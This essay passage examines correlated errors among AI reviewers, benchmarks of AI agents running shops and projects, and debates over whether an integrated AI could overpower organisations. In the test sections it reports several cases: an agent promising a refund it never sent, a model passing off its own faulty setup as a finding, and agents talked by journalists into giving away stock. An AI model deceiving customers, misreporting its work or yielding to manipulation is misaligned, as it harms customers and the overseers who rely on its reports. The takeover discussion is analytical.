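The satellite project has no automatic checker like Lean, so it depends more on reviewers. A designer who reviews their own work brings the same misunderstanding to both jobs. One wrong figure for the amplifier's efficiency could therefore make three calculations wrong even though they agreed with each other. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup unit was useless because it ran the same software as the main one.

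### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a design. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through. For cases in between, let *p* be the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

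share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The two middle rows use correlations researchers have found between language models. Even the lower correlation nearly triples the number of faults that get through.

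### Twenty-seven programs for one job

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the majority answer is used. The usual argument for this method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it.

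Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Two heat engineers who learned from the same textbook could easily make the same mistakes too.

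The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the experiment. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults, and their analysis suggested that minor differences in how the programmers worked wouldn't have helped much.

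In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI agents from several companies, which wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was clear, but Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of it. Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a voting group of three failed 131 times.

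### How often different models make the same mistake

Programs fail for many reasons, so multiple-choice tests give a more direct comparison of models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies.

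In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that excludes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A reviewer that resembles the designer may therefore miss the same faults and also judge the work too generously.

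More recent models show the pattern too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if they were independent. In a larger comparison, top models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three Google models were.

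To estimate how much independent evidence *n* judges provide, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred would still be worth fewer than two.

Stronger models are still better reviewers overall. Based on the averages in the same study, two small open models would both be wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the top models about 5%. But the top models' shared errors limit how much the second model adds.

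Some of the overlap may also come from the tests. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the other top models, the average correlation on one dataset fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Mistakes in the answer key can make good models appear to share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. But on at least one question in that test, all four models studied gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

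Results also vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on a 62-question test. I would give more weight to the larger studies, but a company that wants a second model should measure how much the models' errors overlap on its own kind of work.

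How different models' answers sound isn't enough to judge whether the models will fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and checked which models failed together on ten other tests. Differences in meaning hardly predicted shared failures. Differences in how the text was organised, which they estimated with a file-compression program, were a better predictor. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess overlap in failures as the most similar pairs.

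### A second copy or a second company

Copies of one model share any false information stored in their weights. Their reviews still differ because their answers involve some chance. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that a Claude model had written. Two fresh copies of that model together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one copy and one model from another company caught 56.7%. Of the errors that at least one of the two copies found, both found only about half.

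The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. A weaker outside model did no better than another copy of Claude. The study was small, and Song had to discard some records of doubtful origin.

Larger tests on code also favour mixing models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting in groups of five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

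### Does diversity beat ability?

Varied groups might also find solutions that no single model would. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns a large pool of designers, each of whom knows a few ways to change a design and stops when none of those changes improves it. The theorem assumes that no designer always reaches the best design alone, that every design short of the best can be improved by somebody in the pool, and that everyone agrees on which of two designs is better. If the pool and the team are both large enough, a randomly chosen team will almost certainly beat a team of the individually best designers.

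This happens because the pool contains many copies of each designer. In a big enough pool, the top designers are all copies of the same person and get stuck on the same designs. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the copies have nothing to do with diversity or ability. It gives counterexamples that arise when some of the assumptions are dropped, proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, and rejects Page's reply to an earlier critic, the mathematician Abigail Thompson.

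The critics are right that the theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumptions. If somebody can always improve the design and everybody recognises an improvement, a large enough mixed team can hardly get stuck. The theorem describes one way that diversity can help, but it doesn't justify replacing the satellite's best engineers with randomly chosen ones.

The assumption about copies fits AI better than people, because a company can choose between ten copies of its best model and ten different models. The assumption that everyone can recognise a better answer is harder to satisfy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On about 14% of questions, at least one model had the right answer but the vote missed it.

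In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) build on the theorem to argue that breakthroughs will come from varied groups of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent agent. They expect such groups to search more widely, let some agents speculate while others stay cautious, and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid after an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right, whereas ten copies of a model that found the study convincing might all have given up.

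That is a reasonable worry, but examples like this leave out the dissenters who were wrong and wasted years. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect disagreement to be very little burden on AI groups, which seems optimistic given how much effort teams of agents already put into coordination. Their argument supports keeping some variety in research, where nobody knows which approach will work, but it is weaker for routine engineering, where the best available model may be right more often.

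### Getting variety from one model

A company could also try to get this variety from a single model by sampling many answers or by telling each copy to think differently. Singer and Garzino Demo count both as real sources of diversity, but they think a model's internal critics will share the gaps in its training.

Sampling does help with careless slips. In the debate experiments described earlier, a simple vote among several initial answers beat a single answer. Sampling also helps when a test can pick out a good answer from many bad ones.

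It does much less about mistaken beliefs. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model's outputs stayed similar despite changes to the prompts and randomness settings. On Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, judges given two different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style. Even retraining a small model with a different random seed left the two versions' errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In the cancer study that told GPT-5 to act as various specialists, the role also changed the writing more than the advice.

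### Checks for the satellite

The best check on the amplifier's efficiency is a power meter. Its reading doesn't depend on any designer's or model's assumptions, and it guards against errors in three calculations. Software tests are less independent if the same model writes both the program and the tests, because a misread requirement can end up in both. The expected results should come from another source, such as earlier hardware or the customer.

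A proof checker can help with parts that engineers can describe exactly. For example, they might prove that the software never switches on more equipment than the battery can supply. But if their description lists the radio's power draw as 10 watts when it is really 20, the checker will approve a program that drains the battery, so somebody still has to compare the description with the real radio.

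A second model is useful for work that no test covers, such as looking for a forgotten dependency. To choose one, the company could plant known faults in a copy of the design and record which ones each candidate misses. A strong model that misses different faults from the first is more useful than a weak one chosen only because it comes from another company. The second model should review the design before it sees the first one's conclusions.

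Disagreement between the two is often more useful as an alarm than as a vote. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two separately written programs that controlled its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they differed too much. Swedish railways turned the signals red. On the satellite, a disagreement could send the question to a test bench or a specialist. (It won't catch the cases where both models are wrong in the same way.)

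Human specialists are slow and expensive, so they should start by checking the requirements and the figures that many parts share. The heat engineer should write down an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer can't influence it. The engineer may have learned from the same textbooks as the AI, but may also remember an amplifier that overheated for a reason nobody wrote down.

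## Testing whether an AI can run a whole operation

A company that uses AI agents to design its satellite, with a few people checking the important figures, may wonder whether it still needs a team of specialists. An impressive demonstration can't settle this, because an AI that finishes a project in a week may have succeeded by knowing every field, by working fast, or by running a thousand copies at once. Only the first would show an advantage from integration, that is, from one system spanning all the fields.

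### What a fair test needs

Suppose the company asks a team of six specialists and an AI system to build the same satellite. Both should get the same documents, software, suppliers and access to the customer. Each should have to produce a working satellite, because six reports could each be excellent and still describe parts that don't fit together. Judges shouldn't know who made which design. AI writing is often easy to recognise, so the sharpness of the satellite's pictures would be a better measure than the quality of the paperwork.

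Equal budgets are hard to arrange. A Team-X project takes up to 500 person-hours, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, $50,000 would buy 1.25 billion output tokens. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would take almost five months to write that many. To spend the whole budget within Team-X's four weeks, the company would need at least six agents, and a win might then come from parallel work.

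One way to isolate breadth is to plant faults in a finished design and count how many each side finds. Half the faults lie inside one field, such as a wrong lens formula. The others lie between fields, such as a radio bracket that warms the camera. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Faults inside one field | Faults between fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Six specialists** | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
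| **AI system** | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Speed and extra copies should help the AI find both kinds of fault. If it did worse than the specialists on one kind and better on the other, speed and copies couldn't easily explain the difference, so the result would be good evidence for integration. The two kinds would have to be about equally hard for somebody who knew the relevant fields, which is difficult to guarantee.

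Nobody seems to have run a test that meets all these conditions. The Procter & Gamble experiment had blind judges and random assignment, but it ended at the proposal stage. Other tests follow the work through to a result but don't include a team for comparison.

### Shops run by AI

Running a small shop is a cheap test of whether an AI can handle a whole operation, because the profit depends on buying, pricing and customer service. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. People from Andon restocked the shelves. The agent found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but the shop lost money.

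A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models in three cities and mostly made a profit. Better models helped, and so did ordinary procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, but this helped less. That agent approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

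Andon's Vending-Bench simulates a similar business. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person, though the human figure is a weak standard because it comes from one person's single attempt. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with about $8,000, while Andon estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so its score is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Opus 4.6 also raised its profit by promising a customer a refund that it never sent, which a fair test would have to count against it.

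In April 2026, Andon gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and Luna hired people to work there. This is much closer to running an operation. But there is no similar shop under a human manager to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how much of any profit or loss comes from the AI.

Shops also test integration only weakly. One person can run a vending machine, so the AI has no team of specialists to beat.

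### Simulated companies and real office work

*TheAgentCompany*, a test by researchers mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, puts agents in an imaginary software company with its own files, chat system and simulated colleagues. In 2025, the best agent completed 30% of the test's 175 tasks. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that people usually find easier. In one task, a colleague told an agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent considered the job done and stopped.

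The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and game development. Judges compare the AI's work with what a freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to describe current models, but the design is useful because it judges whether the AI completed the whole project, which is what a client needs. The index excludes projects that require a team, though, so the freelancers had little coordination work that an AI could avoid.

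Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, more recently tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

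In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of an employee. The models can still be useful to Epoch, because an employee can fix a draft that is two thirds right. But an AI running the whole operation would have to notice the faulty third itself before the next piece of work relied on it.

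Broader tests cover many fields, but mostly one at a time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 tasks from 11 areas, including chip design, law, biology and hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. High scores in every area would show that a model could advise on each part of a satellite, but not that it could make the parts fit together.

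### An operating system and three devices

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes larger projects from testing before their release on 9 November. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. A Chinese press summary, 凤凰网's *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), gives more detail on two of the projects.

In the first, an engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. They produced a kernel (the core program that manages the machine), drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, and windows with a login screen. The system runs on a real laptop.

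That is a stricter test than an earlier project faced. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a kernel that started in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and passed its own tests. Code that works in an emulator can still fail on real hardware. But starting up on a laptop doesn't show whether the new system would resist an attacker or keep files safe for years.

A thousand agents working for eight days amount to almost 22 years of agent time, so much of this achievement comes from parallel work. The engineering is impressive, but nearly all of it is in one specialty, software, so it provides little evidence about combining fields.

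For *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. 凤凰网 reports that people supplied only a one-paragraph prompt. Claude wrote the specifications, chose parts from American suppliers, laid out four-layer circuit boards, designed cases for 3D printing and wrote the devices' software. The boards were ready to send to a manufacturer in less than a day. Diode Computers built the prototypes, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). The prototypes worked without any changes to their circuits.

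In these devices, the board has to fit the case and the software has to match the chips. Anthropic says the models it tested a little over a year earlier couldn't reliably lay out a board and struggled to design components that fit together. Those models already had broad general knowledge, so knowing many fields wasn't enough. The ability to combine them seems to have come later.

Three successes are a small sample. A system with a 63% success rate would get three in a row about a quarter of the time. The devices are also simple enough that one skilled engineer might design each of them alone. Anthropic didn't give the same paragraph to a human team.

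Outside users are starting to add cases. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) got a complete design for a music synthesiser built around a ready-made processor board, after some back and forth with the model. OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra in September was narrower. Posch (2026) explains in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* that the model started from a circuit diagram somebody had supplied.

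The closest comparison between an AI and people comes from biology. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, using design software but no human help, matched or beat skilled operators at designing proteins. It chose where each protein should attach to its target, picked the tools and recovered from failures. It produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 targets. But the test compared it with people who run these tools, not with a team that takes a drug all the way to patients.

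In another project, Mythos 5 worked for over a week with only high-level input from people. It gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. This model did better than one recently published in *Science*, although it was 100 times smaller. The project needed both biology and machine learning, and the result had to work as a whole, so it is some of the best evidence so far that an AI can integrate different fields. However, the two projects had different budgets, and Mythos 5 could learn from the earlier group's published work.

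### Why the AIs failed

Few of the reported failures come from missing specialist knowledge. During Project Vend's second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price. Both agents supported the idea until somebody mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The model had very likely read about this well-known law, but it didn't apply that knowledge while running a shop. The partners who built Ariane 5 made the same kind of mistake.

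Losing track of a project's state is more relevant to integration, because one agent with one record is supposed to prevent it. In one run of Vending-Bench, an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. Failures in that test didn't clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a bigger window might not have helped. Some of the freelance projects failed because the AI's work was inconsistent, for example when a house looked different from one picture to the next. A misunderstanding between team members might cause the same mistake, but here a single system made it. Newer models seem to use written notes better. In a card game that Anthropic used as a test, keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

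Poor judgement is probably the most common problem in the recent tests. While planning an experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The same system set the limit and interpreted the results, so the mistake didn't come from a handoff between colleagues. Integration doesn't cause this weakness, but it doesn't cure it either. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly thinks that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, so they are harder to describe.

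The risk of manipulation by outsiders is a reason to keep some of the work divided. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let a version of the Project Vend agent run a vending machine in its newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away its stock and used forged board documents to get around a second agent acting as chief executive. The business went more than $1,000 into debt. Many companies require one person to approve an order and another to pay for it, so that a fraudster has to fool both. Giving both jobs to a single AI removes that protection. Adding a second copy of the AI restores only part of it if the same story persuades both copies.

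Physical limits affect any designer, however broad their knowledge. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, published by an investment firm, Keil (2026) points out that the best models can already design circuit boards, find parts and explain how to assemble them. Robots may eventually do more of the assembly. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a set of simulated robot tasks, compared with 27.6% for an older Claude model, according to 凤凰网.

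Keil's first drone took eight months. The parts arrived in February, but Keil forgot about them until June and then set the drone on fire in July. A good AI manager would have saved the four months between February and June, and a simulation might have prevented the fire, but the parts would still have taken a month to arrive.

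## Judging whether integration would give an AI system power over organisations

An AI that ran the whole satellite project would have beaten one team of six engineers. Some writers expect much more from a system that spans every field, and think it could overtake large companies or even governments. Their argument has three premises:

1. The need to coordinate specialists limits what large organisations can achieve.
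2. A broad AI system escapes much of that limit.
3. The gain is large enough to outcompete firms or states.

The first premise supports the conclusion only if the limit is very large. Suppose coordination takes up a share *q* of an organisation's costs and an AI eliminates that share entirely. The organisation can then produce 1/(1 − *q*) times as much for the same money. If *q* is a half, roughly the figure for Team-X, output doubles. Even an organisation that spent 90% of its budget on coordination would produce only ten times as much.

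Overtaking the world would take far more than that. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the project only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A project could become 10,000 times as productive just by saving on coordination only if coordination had been taking up 99.99% of its budget.

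The argument is stronger if coordination also limits an organisation's size. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. If a company's cost per unit falls by 10% each time it doubles in size, using AI to grow tenfold would cut that cost by about 30%. That saving could bankrupt most of its competitors, but it would be little help against an army.

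The second premise requires an AI to avoid the difficulty of translating between fields, keep track of the project's state, avoid waiting for people and suppliers, and have copies that all want the same thing. The third requires rivals to be unable to do the same.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. If an AI finishes the satellite early because it calculates quickly or because a thousand copies share the work, its advantage comes from speed or numbers. Breadth matters most when the AI sees a connection that no team would have found.

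Bostrom also lists advantages digital minds would have in working together. Developers could duplicate them as often as they liked, the duplicates could have the same goals, and some kinds could share memories. Matching goals would remove the motive engineers have to pad their numbers, and shared memories would deal with lost project state.

The guide suggests that one fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group, because a group has to divide the task and communicate. Somebody who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only a bit faster than one. A group may have more varied ideas, but a fast mind could try several approaches in turn. (The research on shared errors suggests that copies of one model would find this harder than it sounds.)

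Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. He argued that a thousand scientists who have between them read all of a field's papers cannot match a single scientist who has read every paper and can connect them directly. In a later debate, when he and Ngo discussed why AI might improve faster than humans did, Yudkowsky said that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could plausibly just run more and more of an AI.

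The hidden-profile tests on language models support the point about scientists, since one agent with all the facts did far better than a group that had to pool them. But those groups consisted of copies of one model, so the results are also evidence that copies don't automatically pool information well.

Yudkowsky's overall forecast was much bolder. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" that would take weeks or hours and produce an AI able to make decades' worth of technological advances in a short time. That forecast rests mainly on an AI improving its own design, so one can agree that a scientist who has read everything would be formidable without expecting such a sudden increase.

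### Companies made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what form such an advantage might take in business. He imagines a Google in which AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, all following one strategy. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. A company could also copy a whole team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand different projects.

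Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a company, because the models would exchange their internal representations instead of words. The teams of agents described earlier mostly exchanged messages, notes and code. If 200,000 copies each wrote 100 tokens a second, their combined 20 million tokens a second would fill a million-token context window in a twentieth of a second. The central copy, mega-Sundar, would therefore have to rely on summaries, as Pichai does, or learn by changing its weights. Patel imagines both, but gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

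*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that people collaborate because no one can hold all knowledge in one head, live long enough to learn everything, or copy what they know into somebody else. On this view, institutions such as prices and contracts help separate people work together, so a unified AI would no more need them than the two halves of a brain need to trade. The essay also points out that the same few general models are the best at nearly every task AI can do, which leaves little reason to train a separate model for each profession.

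Several readers replied that this confuses ability with context. A general model still needs information about a particular job, and giving different copies different information turns them into specialists. The essay's author answered that most jobs need little such information. People usually become competent within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general professional skill, which the AI would already have. Another reader pointed to a company's internal documents, its secrets and the record of an AI's own earlier reasoning, none of which other copies have by default.

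By the end of the exchange, they disagreed about whether the important context in the world grows faster than a model's capacity to absorb it. The answer may vary by organisation. One agent might be able to track the satellite's seven dependencies and the reasons for its main decisions. A company with 200,000 workers produces far more context, so treating it as a single mind is less realistic.

Learning on the job could make sharing skills harder still, because copies that change their own weights as they work may gradually become incompatible. One reader compared sharing skills to sharing software, where copying somebody else's code is easy but making it work safely with your own takes a lot of work.

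Even perfect sharing might not produce one giant company. Patel starts from Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because doing some things inside a company is cheaper than arranging them on the market. If AI makes internal coordination cheaper, firms should grow. But AI could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, write contracts and check deliveries, which would favour smaller firms. In Coase's theory, firm size depends on how the two costs compare, so a fall in one of them isn't enough to predict whether firms will grow.

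Patel doesn't think a single company would inevitably take over the economy either. He draws on the writer Gwern Branwen to argue that a company's internal plans need an outside test, such as profit and loss. If mega-Sundar misjudges what customers want, every copy may carry out the mistake efficiently. A company that owned everything would have no competitors to expose the mistake.

### Many sources of progress

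Hanson doubts that one small project could ever get so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons. Several concern where progress comes from:

- Brains, cities and economies depend less on their overall design than on a mass of details that work well.
- Humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture.
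- Most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

Elsewhere, Hanson imagines somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence. A small project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, and he can't see how it could.

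One reader complained that the works cited in Hanson's list don't support his claims nearly as strongly as he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed. One company can now train a single language model that is useful in law, medicine and programming. This counts against part of Hanson's argument, that a broadly capable system would probably need thousands of good modules, which no single project could improve fast enough. But no company has left all the others behind within weeks. When Epoch tried to automate its own work, models from two rival companies shared first place.

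Eric Drexler, who proposed in 2019 that advanced AI would take the form of many specialised services, offers an economic reason for dividing work among different models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025), he notes that the computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase both together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computing to train. The computing for one model with 500 billion parameters (its weights) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each. Together they would have ten times the capacity of the single model, and each would be cheaper to run.

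In Drexler's view, large general models still have a role in choosing which specialists to use and combining their results, which makes generality a specialty of its own. This brings back some of the coordination that a single mind was supposed to avoid, although he expects AI to get better at managing it.

One objection is that developers have mostly kept building general models. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that specialised systems regularly lose their lead to the next general one. Drexler accepts that training models on everything has been unexpectedly powerful, and explains that specialised models need experts to choose the data and judge the results. His calculation leaves out the cost of those experts, which he thinks AI assistance is now reducing.

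How an AI system is divided internally doesn't determine how many people control it. If Drexler is right that the best systems consist of thousands of specialists, that would weaken the case for a single all-knowing model, but one company could still own all the specialists and the model that directs them. Drexler notes that a model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources.

### Societies that already think

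Séb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and, as *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* notes, writes in a personal capacity. In *Séb Krier* (2025), a set of short notes, he calls the idea of one model that does everything the "single genius model". He objects that computing and context windows are limited, and that most innovations come from cooperation and competition. He thinks smarter agents still help, but that much of the remaining improvement will come from organising them better. In a longer statement reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, and argues that demand and cost will produce many specialised systems.

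Fortune (2026) similarly argues that human societies innovate as a "collective brain" and that leaders pay too much attention to famous individuals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Séb Krier, continued*. They think general ability may first appear in groups of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs, and that safety research should prepare for this.

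But if innovation is a social product, a society of AI agents might produce it too. *AGIs as collectives* points out that humans overtook chimpanzees because millions of people built up a shared culture, and that copies of one AI could also pool what they learn. Krier's argument is therefore a good reason to expect many agents, but a weaker reason to expect that they will have many owners or that people will remain essential.

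The economist Glen Weyl goes further than Krier and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligent because they can do things that no individual can. His example is Japanese factories, where managers chose the most useful information about the whole process and shared it with line workers, who then improved their own steps. Weyl thinks that separating AI from people makes it less useful and more dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would correct its mistakes.

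As Weyl suggests, anyone who claims that AI will overpower organisations has to compare it with whole organisations rather than with one clever person. But organisations can be powerful and still react slowly. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee may try to stop the thief, but the company as a whole doesn't work out a response at that moment. It relies on the procedures that put the employee there, which were designed perhaps months earlier. An AI that could apply all of a company's knowledge within seconds would have an advantage even if it knew nothing the company didn't.

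An AI system might also know less than the people in the organisation. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* argues that much of what people know is local or hard to put into words, so an AI from outside would have the same difficulty acquiring it as a central planner.

### Rivals with similar AI

A broad AI might make one company twice as productive as it was with human specialists. If its competitors adopt an equally good AI, their productivity doubles too, and no company gains on the others. The leading models all cover roughly the same fields, so breadth alone doesn't give any of their owners an advantage over the others.

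Being first could still matter, depending on how fast AI improves. A company three months ahead of its rivals would be about 19% more productive than them if AI doubles every company's productivity once a year, but eight times as productive if AI doubles it every month. Christiano similarly thought that a decisive advantage would probably need a rapid jump in ability that took most of the world by surprise. In that case, a company's resources might suddenly go from 0.01% of the value of the world's resources to most of it, for example because AI research capacity had become far more valuable than anything else.

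Companies may also differ in how well they use the same AI. The photolithography firms that failed to adapt to new designs had organised themselves around the old ones. An established company might give a model to each department and keep the old handoffs between them, while a new company gives the model the whole job. The new company could then benefit from integration even though both use the same model. Patel expects labour to stop being an advantage once companies can copy it, leaving private knowledge and data as the main difference between companies. For example, General Motors might get an AI as good as Tesla's engineers, but it wouldn't have Tesla's driving records.

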